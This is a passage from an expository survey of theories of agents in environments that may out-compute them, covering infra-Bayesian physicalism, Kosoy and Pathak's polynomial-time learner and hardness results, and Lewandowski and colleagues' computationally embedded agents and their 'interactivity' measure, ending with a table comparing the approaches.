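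A more troubling objection applies to infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of the theory. An agent that assumes the worst about everything it hasn't observed will suppose that unobserved places already contain every kind of suffering. If further copies of the same suffering matter very little, the agent gives almost no weight to causing one more, and it acts as if no event had negative value. Defenders reply that this follows only if the hypotheses leave open that anything may be simulated somewhere. Nobody yet knows whether the theory can work without that feature.

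Computing time is the other obstacle. Kosoy had already found learners whose regret grows like √T for a large class of robust bandits, and *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended the theory to some tasks in which actions change the state. Neither result came with a fast algorithm. Kosoy and Pathak supply one for the special case where the options and outcomes are points in two balls and the law is a set of linear equations linking the chosen option to the average outcome. Their learner runs in polynomial time, and its regret grows like √T apart from logarithmic factors, a rate no learner can improve on.

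A simpler version of the learner keeps a region of average outcomes that it has reason to treat as possible, and picks the option with the best worst case within that region. It plays that option many times and, if the average result falls outside the region, enlarges the region to include it. The learner may never discover some outcomes that the law permits, but this does no harm as long as the adversary never uses them.

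Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several small generalisations of the special case are NP-hard, so a fast learner for any of them would provide fast solutions to a large family of problems that computer scientists believe have none. Therefore, although an infra-Bayesian agent can have hypotheses about a world with more computing power than it has, finding its best action may still require more computation than it can perform.

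### Agents that the environment computes

All these approaches start with a reasoner and then ask what kind of environment it can cope with. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, start with an environment and build the agent inside it. Their environment has two properties:

- **Universality:** it can simulate any Turing machine.
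- **Uniform locality:** every part of it changes by the same rule, which depends only on that part and a finite neighbourhood.

The Game of Life has both properties. Each cell's next state depends on the cell and its eight neighbours, and the grid as a whole can run any program.

An embedded automaton is an agent that occupies a finite region of such an environment. It has an internal state θ, receives an input x, produces an output π(x; θ) and changes its state to u(x; θ). The environment's own rule carries out all these steps. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the input region contains everything outside the agent that can affect its next state, the agent faces a standard kind of learning problem, in which it sees only part of a world with infinitely many possible states. Because the agent's memory is finite, there are always patterns of behaviour it cannot produce, however much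 memory is added.

This reverses the assumption that the environment contains nothing as powerful as the reasoner, since here the environment always has more computing power than the agent. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore don't ask the agent to find the best fixed policy. They measure how well it keeps adapting, using a quantity they call interactivity, where K is program length:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

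Behaviour covers both inputs and outputs, and the second term is the length of the shortest program that produces the future when given the past. If an agent sees only its own outputs, the difference is close to zero when it prints 0 for ever, because both terms are small, and also when it prints coin tosses, because both are large. If it repeats a block of 1,000 random digits that it printed earlier, the first term is about 1,000 bits and the second is small, so its interactivity is nearly 1,000. But the agent has to store the block to do this.

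The main theorem generalises the connection with memory. Over long periods, the highest interactivity an agent can reach has upper and lower bounds that depend on its capacity. Since no program can compute K, a second theorem uses a version of interactivity that the agent can estimate. This version compares the prediction errors the agent would make if it stopped learning with those it makes if it continues. An agent that tries to maximise the difference is limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning.

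The last part follows almost directly from the definition, because an agent that stops learning makes both errors equal and scores zero. Lewandowski and colleagues describe the link between interactivity and the ability to adapt as a speculative thesis. In their experiments, neural networks with only linear layers sustained interactivity, and deeper ones achieved more of it, but the nonlinear networks they tested did not sustain it. The theory contributes a precise model in which no agent, however large, can out-compute its world, but it gives no bound on an agent's prediction errors or on what it might lose to a hostile neighbour.

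### Choosing an approach

A model-builder whose environment may contain equals or superiors can choose among the following.

| Approach | What it promises | Against whom | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff mixture, judged only by total loss | at most K bits worse than any K-bit computable predictor | any source | forecasts may never approach the truth |
| Shared reflective oracle | correct forecasts of equals, and play close to equilibrium in known repeated games | reasoners that use the same oracle | an uncomputable common oracle, and nothing more powerful in the world |
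| Randomised forecasting | calibration | anyone who cannot see the coin | private randomness, and forecasts that may say little |
| Logical induction | no unlimited profit at the reasoner's expense | polynomial-time traders with continuous orders | very slow learning, and no method for choosing actions |
| Infra-Bayesianism | close to the best reward that the true law guarantees | any environment that obeys a law in the class | lost reward in safe worlds, and fast algorithms only in special cases |
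| Computationally embedded agent | a measure of continued adaptation, bounded by capacity | a world that always out-computes the agent | no bound on errors or losses |
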